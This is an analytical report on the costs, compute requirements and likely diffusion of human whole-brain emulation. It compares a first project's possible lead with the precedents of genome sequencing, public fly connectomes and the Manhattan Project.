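The cost range for the functional model covers a million to a hundred million measurements of how neurons in dishes change. Each measurement would cost $30–100 in materials and microscope time, plus a share of the equipment. A very rich person could pay for a million, and a large company could pay for a hundred million. If the rules for how neurons change depended so much on circumstances that the project needed ten billion measurements, they would cost $500 billion to $1 trillion, and perhaps nobody would pay for them.

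Most of this work would also apply to every later person, but a project that had learned the rules from experiments might have to repeat some of those experiments on neurons with each new person's genes.

A project could also simulate small parts of neurons molecule by molecule. A simulated measurement currently costs between $20,000 and $2 million, but it records the whole course of a change, whereas a laboratory measurement records only the end. A project would need 10 to 100 times fewer simulated measurements than laboratory ones, by the memo's guess. Laboratory work is still cheaper overall, but better algorithms could make simulation the cheaper method. The companies with the most chips would then have an advantage in finding the rules as well as in running the emulations.

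### Imaging one brain

The estimate for electron microscopy scales up from a mouse brain, which twenty of the best current systems would need about four years to image, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. If each machine lasts four years, the project would need about 47,500 of them. The memo's range for buying and maintaining one is $1 million to $20 million, so the total could be from about $50 billion to $950 billion. The memo's figure of $100 billion is near the low end.

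Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until cheaper optical microscopes can resolve individual connections. The best current method images about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope-year, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Another kind of optical microscope works 56 times faster but can't yet capture enough detail. Combining it with the better tissue preparation, which nobody has yet done, would cut the scan to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would then take about 16,000 microscopes, which at up to $250,000 each would cost up to about $4 billion.

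The project might also have to image the tissue several times, because each pass can show only four to six kinds of protein and the functional model may depend on many more. Imaging 20 proteins would take about four passes and raise the cost to around $16 billion.

These figures don't include tracing the neurons through the images. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the computer's mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take 150 million people a full year. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of reconstructing a neuron, from preparing the tissue to checking the result, at about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. For 86 billion human neurons, that would be $8.6 trillion. To bring the total down to $4 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall about 2,000-fold, to less than five cents. It has fallen 165-fold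 since researchers mapped the first worm in the 1980s. The memo's price for a scan depends partly on its forecast that AI will make tracing almost free.

Storing the images could also cost billions. The memo allows for about one zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues expect 2 to 2.8. Even with 128-fold compression, the best they report, renting storage for that much data at the memo's price of $20 per terabyte a month would cost $3.8–5.3 billion a year. The project could save most of this by buying its own storage, and it could delete the images once it had extracted the few petabytes of wiring data it needed.

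A second scan would be cheaper because the project could reuse its microscopes. If they lasted four years and the project scanned one person a year, they would cost about $1 billion per brain. A project willing to spend four years scanning a single brain could match that cost with 4,000 microscopes. So the first project to build a scanning factory could add emulated people to its workforce, or sell scans, more cheaply than a newcomer could make its first scan.

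The factory would be hard to hide, though. Manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so suppliers of lasers and cameras would notice an order for 16,000. Competitors might hear of it well before the project had an emulation, but they might still have to wait for their own microscopes if the first order had used up the supply.

Extra money can shorten the work only up to a point. Preparing the tissue takes several weeks no matter how many technicians work on it, and a careful project would test the whole process on a mouse before destroying a human brain. Even with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, getting from present knowledge to a human emulation would take at least six months and could easily take more than a year, according to the memo. Hanson's one-year lead therefore requires that rivals have already done much of the work when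 the first project succeeds. A rich government that started from nothing on the day of the announcement would probably take longer than a year.

### What one copy needs

The memo's running cost is based on a model with five electrical compartments per neuron, one of the levels of detail that Zanichelli and colleagues consider. The model updates all 170 trillion connections 10,000 times a second, which takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 can do about 67 trillion of the required operations a second, so the calculation alone would need about 209,000 chips. The chips' much higher advertised speeds are for the dense, regular arithmetic of AI models, which runs on circuits that brain simulation can't use.

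Most of those updates would be unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. A program could instead update each connection only when a signal arrived, calculating how the connection had changed since the last one. This would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, by the memo's estimate. The memo also includes the slower changes that allow an emulation to learn, which Zanichelli and colleagues' model leaves out.

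Memory then limits the project before speed does. The state of the connections takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy needs around 40,000 chips. The memo's figure of 20,000 assumes that the project can delete many of the weakest connections without changing the person. Deleting still more would reduce the number to 10,000. No one has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such deletions, so 40,000 is the safer figure.

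Zanichelli and colleagues agree that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware limits for brains of mammalian size. Sandberg and Bostrom's older estimate is less encouraging, since it allows 8,000 terabytes of memory for even their simplest model, enough to fill 100,000 H100s. The largest simulations so far fall well short of the memo's target. In 2024, researchers ran a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, but it was about 120 times slower than a brain.

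At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year if they run continuously. With 10,000 or 40,000 chips, the yearly cost would be $175 million or $700 million. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation of one running at ordinary human speed on 20,000 chips would cost 200 times as much and could not compete on price.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so about 5,600 of these chips could hold as much data as 20,000 H100s. Each costs more to rent than an H100, so the total cost would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of chips.

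### About five times human speed

Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of brain activity, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. The machine must complete each step within 100 microseconds to match the speed of a living brain, within 20 microseconds to run at five times that speed, and within 10 to run at ten times.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron needs about 345 operations per step, so a chip must do roughly 1.5 billion operations, which takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step can last only 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the connections and for messages between chips. At ten times, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed.

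A project could run the emulation faster by giving each chip fewer neurons. With 200,000 chips, computing the neurons would take only 1.1 microseconds per step. The emulation might then run at 20 times human speed, which would leave about 4 microseconds per step for everything else. It would cost ten times as much per hour as before but think only four times as fast, so an hour of its thought would cost 2.5 times as much. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

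Getting past that point would require much faster links, or special hardware that kept more of the brain close together. The project might also use simpler neuron models, which can take about a hundredth of the computation, or longer time steps. Either simplification would work only if the brain doesn't depend on the detail it removes. Until something changes, an emulated team would need two years to do ten years of thinking, rather than the few days Shulman had in mind.

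### Who has enough chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share of the AI computing sold since 2022 at around 25 per cent. The memo's forecast for the world total is 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 copies. If these shares still hold then, the five companies could run about 1,400 copies between them, including 500 run by Google.

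The companies that develop the best AI often rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five leading developers were using in December 2025, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of theirs. Even Google couldn't easily switch all its chips to running emulations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how Google divides them between its AI laboratory, its own products and its cloud customers, all of which would lose computing power.

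Chinese companies have much less computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026), uses satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country. The estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. All Chinese companies together had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to figures from The New York Times in the chip newsletter *Weekly*.

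The table shows how many copies each could run if it did nothing else. The last column assumes each copy needs a thousandth as many chips.

| Owner or user | H100-equivalents | Copies at 20,000 chips each | Copies at 20 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 87 | 87,000 |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 1,583,000 | 79 | 79,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | 1,190,000 | 59 | 59,000 |
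| All Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 1,160,000 | 58 | 58,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,100,000 | 55 | 55,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

These numbers could be wrong by several times, partly because Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by how fast a chip does 8-bit arithmetic, while an emulation mostly needs memory. China is currently far behind in memory, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. That would hurt Huawei's AI customers more than an emulation project, so China could be closer to the United States in emulation than in AI by 2028.

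Governments could take control of chips they don't own. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three-quarters of the most advanced AI clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If those clusters held three-quarters of the 40 million chips, a government that seized them all could run 1,500 copies. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 7,500 people. Today's chips could not run the many millions of copies that Shulman expected. The 1,500 copies would need more than two and a half years to match the 20,000 researcher-years in the earlier example, and the country could not use its AI chips for anything else during that time.

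But the number of available chips is growing quickly. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, which could hold 185 copies. Huawei's Horinger site should have 141,000 H100-equivalents by then, enough for seven copies, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

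Many companies could afford a first emulation if they believed it would work. The functional model would cost $5 billion, microscopes $4 billion, and storage and tests $1 billion, for a total of about $10 billion. America's largest technology companies will together spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or about $10 billion every five or six days. Chinese companies have less to spare. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so a $10 billion project would take up almost a fifth of its budget.

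### Renting by the hour

A group wouldn't need to own a data centre to run an emulation. In a 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, James Miller gave the example of a group renting off-peak computing until it had proved that its emulation worked. He expected many firms and rich individuals to accept a large loss for the prestige of being first.

Miller's plan looks even better with the memo's figures than he thought. Huawei's Horinger site cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost $1.6 billion to build. Renting them for the thousand hours he had in mind would cost $40 million, a fortieth as much. His group's $300 million would pay for 7,500 hours, or about ten months. At five times human speed, the emulation would live through more than four years, and the group could learn a good deal about whether it stayed sane.

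Miller guesses that the first emulation would run at a tenth of human speed. A group that accepted that speed might need even fewer fast chips, because the emulation could perhaps keep much of its state in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper, and load each part when needed. The backers would still have good evidence that emulation worked, although they couldn't use such a slow emulation for much.

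Off-peak computing is harder to find than it was in 2008. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes AI chips as scarce and wants American companies and allies to have priority. Miller's group could use off-peak hours, because an emulation can pause whenever a paying customer needs the machines and resume later from a saved state. But the emulation would still need thousands of chips connected by fast links, and few companies have that many in one place.

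Companies that rent computing can also lose access to it. Chinese companies will have access to about a million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds this year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post forecast reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). But in late November, Parekh described American moves to block Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside China. If these moves succeed, the companies could lose much of that computing, whatever they are willing to pay.

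A project that rents chips could therefore produce a first emulation much more easily than it could profit from one. Running a thousand copies would cost $350 billion a year, more than half of what the big American technology companies are spending on all their new clusters. At that scale, the project would need the support of the chips' owners, who could demand a share of the technology.

### If running costs fall a thousandfold

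If the running cost fell by a factor of 1,000 through the early savings that Hanson expected, a copy would need 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, a fifth of the professional's wage. At five times human speed, it would do the equivalent of an hour of human work for $8. A university or a medium-sized firm could buy the hardware for about $1.6 million. The world's 40 million chips could hold two million copies.

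Many more people could then run an emulation, but the five largest owners would still have 71 per cent of the chips and could run about 1.4 million copies. Even with cheaper emulations, one actor could still have a far larger workforce than anyone else, unless the cost fell so far that computing was no longer scarce.

Chip owners might also keep much of the profit. If a copy running at ordinary human speed did $200 worth of work an hour on 20 chips, its employer could afford up to $10 an hour for each chip, five times the present price. If many firms could make emulations, they would bid up the price of chips. A single project that controlled the technology could negotiate better terms, although AI companies would be bidding for the same chips.

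Faster calculation alone would not cut the number of chips a thousandfold, because the chips' memory is also a limit. Twenty H100s hold 1.6 terabytes, less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion connections, so the project would need to reproduce the person from far less data than the wiring contains. There is some reason to think this is possible. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second, which about 15 H100s could perform, might be enough to match the brain's abilities. But he was estimating the computation needed to do the same tasks, and a program could do those tasks without being any particular person.

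One way to shrink an emulation would be to train a smaller neural network on its activity. The memo suggests this could work for a few seconds of behaviour but expresses much less confidence about months or years, in which a person's memories and beliefs change. To collect examples of such changes, the project might have to run the full emulation for years. The smaller network might only be a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it would no longer follow the brain's own rules.

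A smaller emulation would also be easier to steal. Over the gigabit connection in the earlier example, a thief could copy 1.6 terabytes in less than four hours instead of two years. If costs fell only because memory and chips became cheaper, the file would stay as large as before and take just as long to copy.

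## Does genome sequencing suggest that emulation would spread?

Genome sequencing is probably the closest precedent for scanning a human brain. Both require expensive machines that read a lot of detail from human tissue, and computers that piece the results together. A company that wanted to sell the data raced a public project to finish the first human genome, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Two decades later, sequencing one cost about $500.

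Sandberg thought that once somebody was willing to pay for it, researchers could build the technology for large-scale brain scanning in about a decade, as they had for the genome. But he had no good idea how long it would take to interpret the scans, so his comparison covers only scanning, one of the three inputs an emulation needs.

### A public project and a private rival

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to find the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) led the American side. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, 20 universities and research centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing. The United States spent about $2.7 billion, but this also paid for better technology, chromosome maps and the genomes of several other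 species. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence alone cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories should put new human sequences online within 24 hours of producing them. The previous American rule had allowed six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch errors. Supporters of the 24-hour rule also worried that gene patents would hold back research.

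Some of the project's scientists and administrators feared that hasty release would lower the quality of the data. The rule also conflicted with policies in several countries that encouraged patents. It survived largely because two funders, the US National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had to make exceptions to their policies to stay in the project.

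In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his backers founded the company Celera to sequence the whole human genome within three years. Celera had $300 million in private funding, according to miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project*. Venter planned to release data every three months. When the public project complained, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

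The public project responded by moving its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and deciding to produce a rough draft first. It made the draft in 15 months, between April 1999 and June 2000, for about $300 million. Extra American money doesn't seem to explain the speed. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US funding rose from $304 million in 1998 to $316 million in 1999, a smaller increase than the year before. Settling for a draft probably helped more, though these figures exclude other countries' spending.

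The race ended in a near tie, although Celera began sequencing about nine years after the public project started. Human Genome News' *Human Genome Project Milestones Celebrated at White House* (2000) describes the celebration in 2000, which Venter attended. The two sides published their drafts in the same week of February 2001.

This is weaker evidence than it looks for Hanson's view that rivals will be close behind the leader, because the two projects weren't independent. They did use somewhat different strategies. The public project mapped the genome before sequencing pieces of it, while Celera sequenced random pieces and had computers assemble them. But *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* notes that Celera combined its own data with the public project's. Celera could download everything the public laboratories produced within a day of its production, and didn't have to give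 them the same access. A secretive emulation project could take advantage of open rivals in the same way.

### What Celera kept for itself

Celera stopped sequencing after it published its draft, but it controlled some of the data for up to two more years. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, counted 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced and the public project had not, about 6 per cent of all known human genes. Academic scientists could use the data for non-commercial research. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product based on it, and drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to Celera's database. They knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003 but paid because, according to Venter, "they didn't want to wait for it".

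Williams, an economist, found that by 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these Celera genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of Celera's genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

The public project may have sequenced the most medically promising genes first, which could explain part of this difference. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it would fall into. Research on the first group increased in 2002 and on the second in 2003, but scientists continued to know less about the second group. Her results are consistent with research on a gene falling permanently a year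 behind when Celera controlled it for an extra year. Overall, she estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

So a short period of control over a small part of the data had effects that lasted for years. This somewhat supports Shulman's concern about what a temporary lead could do. However, Williams measured the research that other people didn't do, not whether Celera gained an advantage. Celera went on to make gene-based medical products, but two years of exclusive data didn't put it far ahead of the rest of the industry. Williams also points out that the race may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner, in which case everyone might have gained from Celera's entry.

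### Cheap genomes from a few makers' machines

The price of sequencing fell enormously after the project ended. The table combines NHGRI's estimates with figures from its cost records, which DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes. The estimates aren't all for sequences of the same quality.

| Date | Approximate cost of one human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million |
| 2003 | $50 million |
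| 2006 | $14 million |
| January 2008 | $3 million |
| Mid-2015 | $4,000 |
| Late 2015 | Under $1,500 |
| 2022 | $500 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell 190,000-fold from 2001 to 2022. If it had halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did for decades, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant attributed this progress to heavy investment, competition and several available technical approaches, and expected brain research to speed up for the same reasons. The importance of having several approaches is easy to see in the data. NHGRI dates the steepest fall in cost from January 2008, when its sequencing centres replaced the method used in the Human Genome Project with newer machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Competition's contribution is harder to judge, since the public project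 had also funded improvements to the technology.

The steepest fall in sequencing prices came almost five years after the public project finished. In 2003 any laboratory in the world could download the human genome for free, but sequencing another one would have cost about $50 million. The data spread almost immediately because funders insisted on it, while the ability to produce more took years to spread. If emulation followed the same course and nobody published the first scan, prices would fall much too late to keep the first project's lead down to a year.

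Later genomes were also cheaper to sequence because the first one already existed. Laboratories now usually produce short fragments and match them against the reference genome, which is much easier than assembling a genome without one. A reference brain would help less. Software trained on the first brain could trace neurons in the second, but technicians would still have to record all of the second person's wiring.

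The cost of brain mapping per neuron has fallen 165-fold since the 1980s, far less than the cost of genome sequencing. If the $4 billion scan in the 2026 memo became 190,000 times cheaper, it would cost about $21,000, and many people could afford to be scanned. They still couldn't afford the $350 million a year needed to run the emulation, so control of the technology would then depend on who had the functional model and the chips.

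Illumina makes most of the machines behind these cheap genomes. It had about 80 per cent of the world market in 2022, according to Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022). Newer companies were challenging it, and one promised a $100 genome, but Illumina still had about 77 per cent of sequencing revenue in 2025. Thousands of laboratories can sequence genomes because Illumina makes its money by selling to them. A company with a similar share of the market for brain scanners would have the same reason to sell widely, unless it could earn more by keeping the scanners and making emulations itself. A government that wanted to stop other countries from scanning people could also put pressure on a single supplier far more easily than on thousands of laboratories.

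### A genome can't do a day's work

A new genome sequence had little immediate strategic value. A drug company that bought Celera's data still had to discover what a gene did and develop a product from it. Even twenty customers paying the highest reported price would have brought in only $300 million a year. A working emulation of an engineer could start designing things on its first day, so its owner would have far more reason than Celera had to keep the technology secret, and rivals far more reason to steal it.

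Governments would have different incentives too. The countries in the Human Genome Project could publish its results without giving anyone a military advantage. A government laboratory that emulated a skilled weapons designer would be very unlikely to put the file online within 24 hours.

Publishing a genome also puts the donor at less risk than publishing an emulation would. About 70 per cent of the original reference sequence came from one anonymous person and the rest from 19 others. This mixture is useful because people's genomes are so similar. A mixture of 20 people's brains wouldn't be an emulation of anyone, so a project would have to publish one person's mind, including memories that could identify them. Volunteers might agree to this, but it would let strangers copy, question and mistreat them.

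Even an open emulation project would have trouble distributing its results, because few people could store a free copy and even fewer could run it. The human genome's three billion bases, at two bits each, take up about 750 megabytes, and Celera gave its genome away on a DVD to people who accepted its terms. The simplest kind of emulation would take up 8,000 terabytes, more than ten million times as much.

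Reading the genome also didn't explain what most of it did, even though everyone had the same sequence. In Williams's data, only 8 per cent of human genes had a well-established link to a disease or other trait by 2009, eight years after the drafts came out. Laboratories used 6 per cent of genes in diagnostic tests. The typical gene had no papers about such links from 2001 to 2009.

The equivalent for emulation would be a public connectome without a functional model. Emulation might need less explanation than medicine does, but a company that found the missing rules could combine them with everyone else's public scans. It would be in a much stronger position than Celera, because those rules would be private and worth far more than 6 per cent of the whole.

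### Public maps of fly brains

So far, researchers who map brains have mostly followed the genome project's open practices. In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium of laboratories, published a complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In June 2026 a second team published a map of a fly's entire nervous system in *Nature*, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

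The brain map with the most neurons is now that of a male fly. Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, worked on it with others for a decade, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), *A connectomics milestone*. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. Anyone can download it. Software engineers soon connected it to the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. This shows how quickly outsiders can start using public data, though it doesn't show that the map behaves like a fly.

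Google has also released its viewing software and an early dataset that combines the structure of a young zebrafish's brain with recordings of its activity. Such data could help outsiders work out the functional model. Others are trying to share the equipment. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to give more biologists access to the technology, led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome.

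These organisations currently lose very little by sharing their maps openly, because no company can earn much from an emulated fly and none of the maps is close to enough to emulate a human worker. The same laboratories might behave differently if a map were worth billions of dollars.

### Eon's simulated fly

Eon Systems, a small San Francisco start-up that wants to emulate human brains, has already shown what outsiders can build from shared data. On 8 March, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). He lists Hanson and Sandberg among Eon's advisers. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then eats.

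Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the company had combined parts that other researchers had already published. The wiring came from FlyWire, and the rules for running it came from a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues. In that model, each neuron adds up the signals it receives while its charge leaks away, and it fires when the charge reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines how strong their connection is. Eon added a published model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body with 87 joints, which another group had based on an X-ray scan.

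The simulation runs in a loop. When the fly's leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates the brain model's taste neurons. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. It then turns this activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom" and runs the body model for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

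The brain model does much less than the video suggests. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. Separate controllers that had already learned to imitate a walking fly work out how to move the six legs. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly many of the brain's signals would affect the body. The visual system is active but has little effect on what the fly does, and Eon hadn't yet connected the escape response to the body. The model also leaves out hunger, hormones and learning, so the fly can't form long-term memories. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

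Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" but didn't say in the announcement how Eon had measured it. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced nearly the same video. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, Eon has at most a partial simulation of a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepted that it was "not a full blown copy".

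That article is mainly about an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The researchers connected a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained an additional network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that the brain behind it is realistic. Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand, so the experiment isn't an exact test of its method. In a public review of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, a reviewer also points out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring may contain something useful for walking.

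The speed of this work matters more for diffusion than the quality of the fly. Eon credits five people with the work, which they finished about 17 months after FlyWire published its connectome. Brunton's team started in December and released its paper about two weeks after Eon's announcement. Brunton had also reviewed several grant applications for similar projects and told The Transmitter that "lots of people have had this idea". When the inputs are public, many groups try the same thing at about the same time, much as Hanson expected. But matching Eon was easy partly because a virtual body with a controller trained to walk could make up for the missing functional model. A rival to a real emulation couldn't use that substitute.

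The reaction to Eon's announcement also complicates Hanson's story, in which news of the first success draws enormous investment into the field. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, calls for agreed standards for judging claims like Eon's. Without them, investors who have heard several false claims might doubt a true one, and rivals could lose months before they started copying the right method. A project that wanted to protect its lead might welcome the confusion.

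Eon has shared much less than it took from others. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* complained that Eon's claims came without a scientific paper or any code, so other researchers couldn't check what it had built. Celera had a similar arrangement with the genome project, though it published far more of its results. Andregg says Eon plans to scan a fly's brain and body together because FlyWire's connectome doesn't include the nerves that run to the muscles. He doesn't say whether the company will publish the scan.

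Public funders couldn't force emulation to spread. The Bermuda rule worked because two funders paid for almost all the public sequencing, and it never applied to Celera. The public project ended Celera's control by sequencing the same genes itself. It could do this within two years because it already had large sequencing centres and hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Brain emulation has far less funding, so if a private company completed the first human scan today, no public project would be ready to repeat it.

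## What do government programmes show about holding a lead?

Governments spend very little on brain emulation now, but a government that badly wanted it could build a large project within a few years. The United States built the Manhattan Project that quickly during the Second World War and made the first atomic bombs. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the race for the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb. Only the United States succeeded before the war ended, and it then had to protect its lead.

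### Four years between two bombs

A poorly run committee controlled the American atomic bomb effort for its first three years. The committee's head filed away an important British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade Washington to take the bomb seriously. The United States then spent $1.8 billion in three years, compared with $15 million in the previous three.

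The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the first estimate of $148 million, according to Stine (2009) in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, which would be more than $120 billion today. If the $10 billion estimate for a first emulation were wrong by the same factor, the real cost would be $150 billion. A frightened government might pay that much, but few companies could.

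The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly builders and plant operators, yet hardly anyone in Congress knew what it was for. When members asked about it, the Secretary of War discouraged them from visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders, still uninformed about the project, gave it what Stine calls essentially a "blank check".

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a history from the US Department of Energy, finds that no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. But in September 1941, almost a year before the Army set the project up, Soviet intelligence heard that Britain and the US were interested in an atomic bomb. The secrecy itself was also a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American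 scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him. If neuroscientists suddenly stopped publishing on how connections between neurons change, that might give rivals a similar hint.

At least three Soviet spies worked at the Los Alamos laboratory at the same time, and none knew about the others. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, had almost the same design as the one the Americans had tested 49 months earlier. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Without spies, the American lead might have lasted five or six years. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the Soviet Union learned which methods had failed as well as which had worked, so it could avoid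 repeating the American failures.

American experts didn't realise how short their lead was. They had expected the Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came.

Even with the stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors. Uranium taken from defeated Germany brought its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year, according to Ord. A rival that stole a finished emulation and already had enough chips would have no factories to build, so the four-year gap between the American and Soviet bombs probably overstates how long an emulation lead would survive a successful theft. But most atomic spies were volunteers who sympathised with communism, and a project staffed by loyal copies might have fewer spies.

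The United States and Britain also tried to control the raw material. By the end of the war they had about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but there was too much low-grade ore elsewhere for this to work for long. A government that led in emulation would have a better chance of controlling chips, because few companies can make the best ones. It would be starting late, though, since Chinese companies already had enough chips for 58 copies at the end of 2025.

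It isn't clear that the United States' four-year nuclear monopoly gave it a decisive strategic advantage. In the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that the country could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and replaced its few bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a vast area and most of its manufacturing to Germany, so the destruction of a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. The United States instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because communist countries would have been outvoted.

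A four-year lead in emulation might be worth much more than a four-year lead in the bomb, because emulated researchers could work on the next emulation, while a bomb can't help design its successor. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon notes that emulations running a thousand times faster than people would experience those four years as four thousand. At the memo's limit of five times human speed, they would experience twenty.

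### Lags from one month to five years

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the bomb with five other technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important. His lags are approximate.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
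| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
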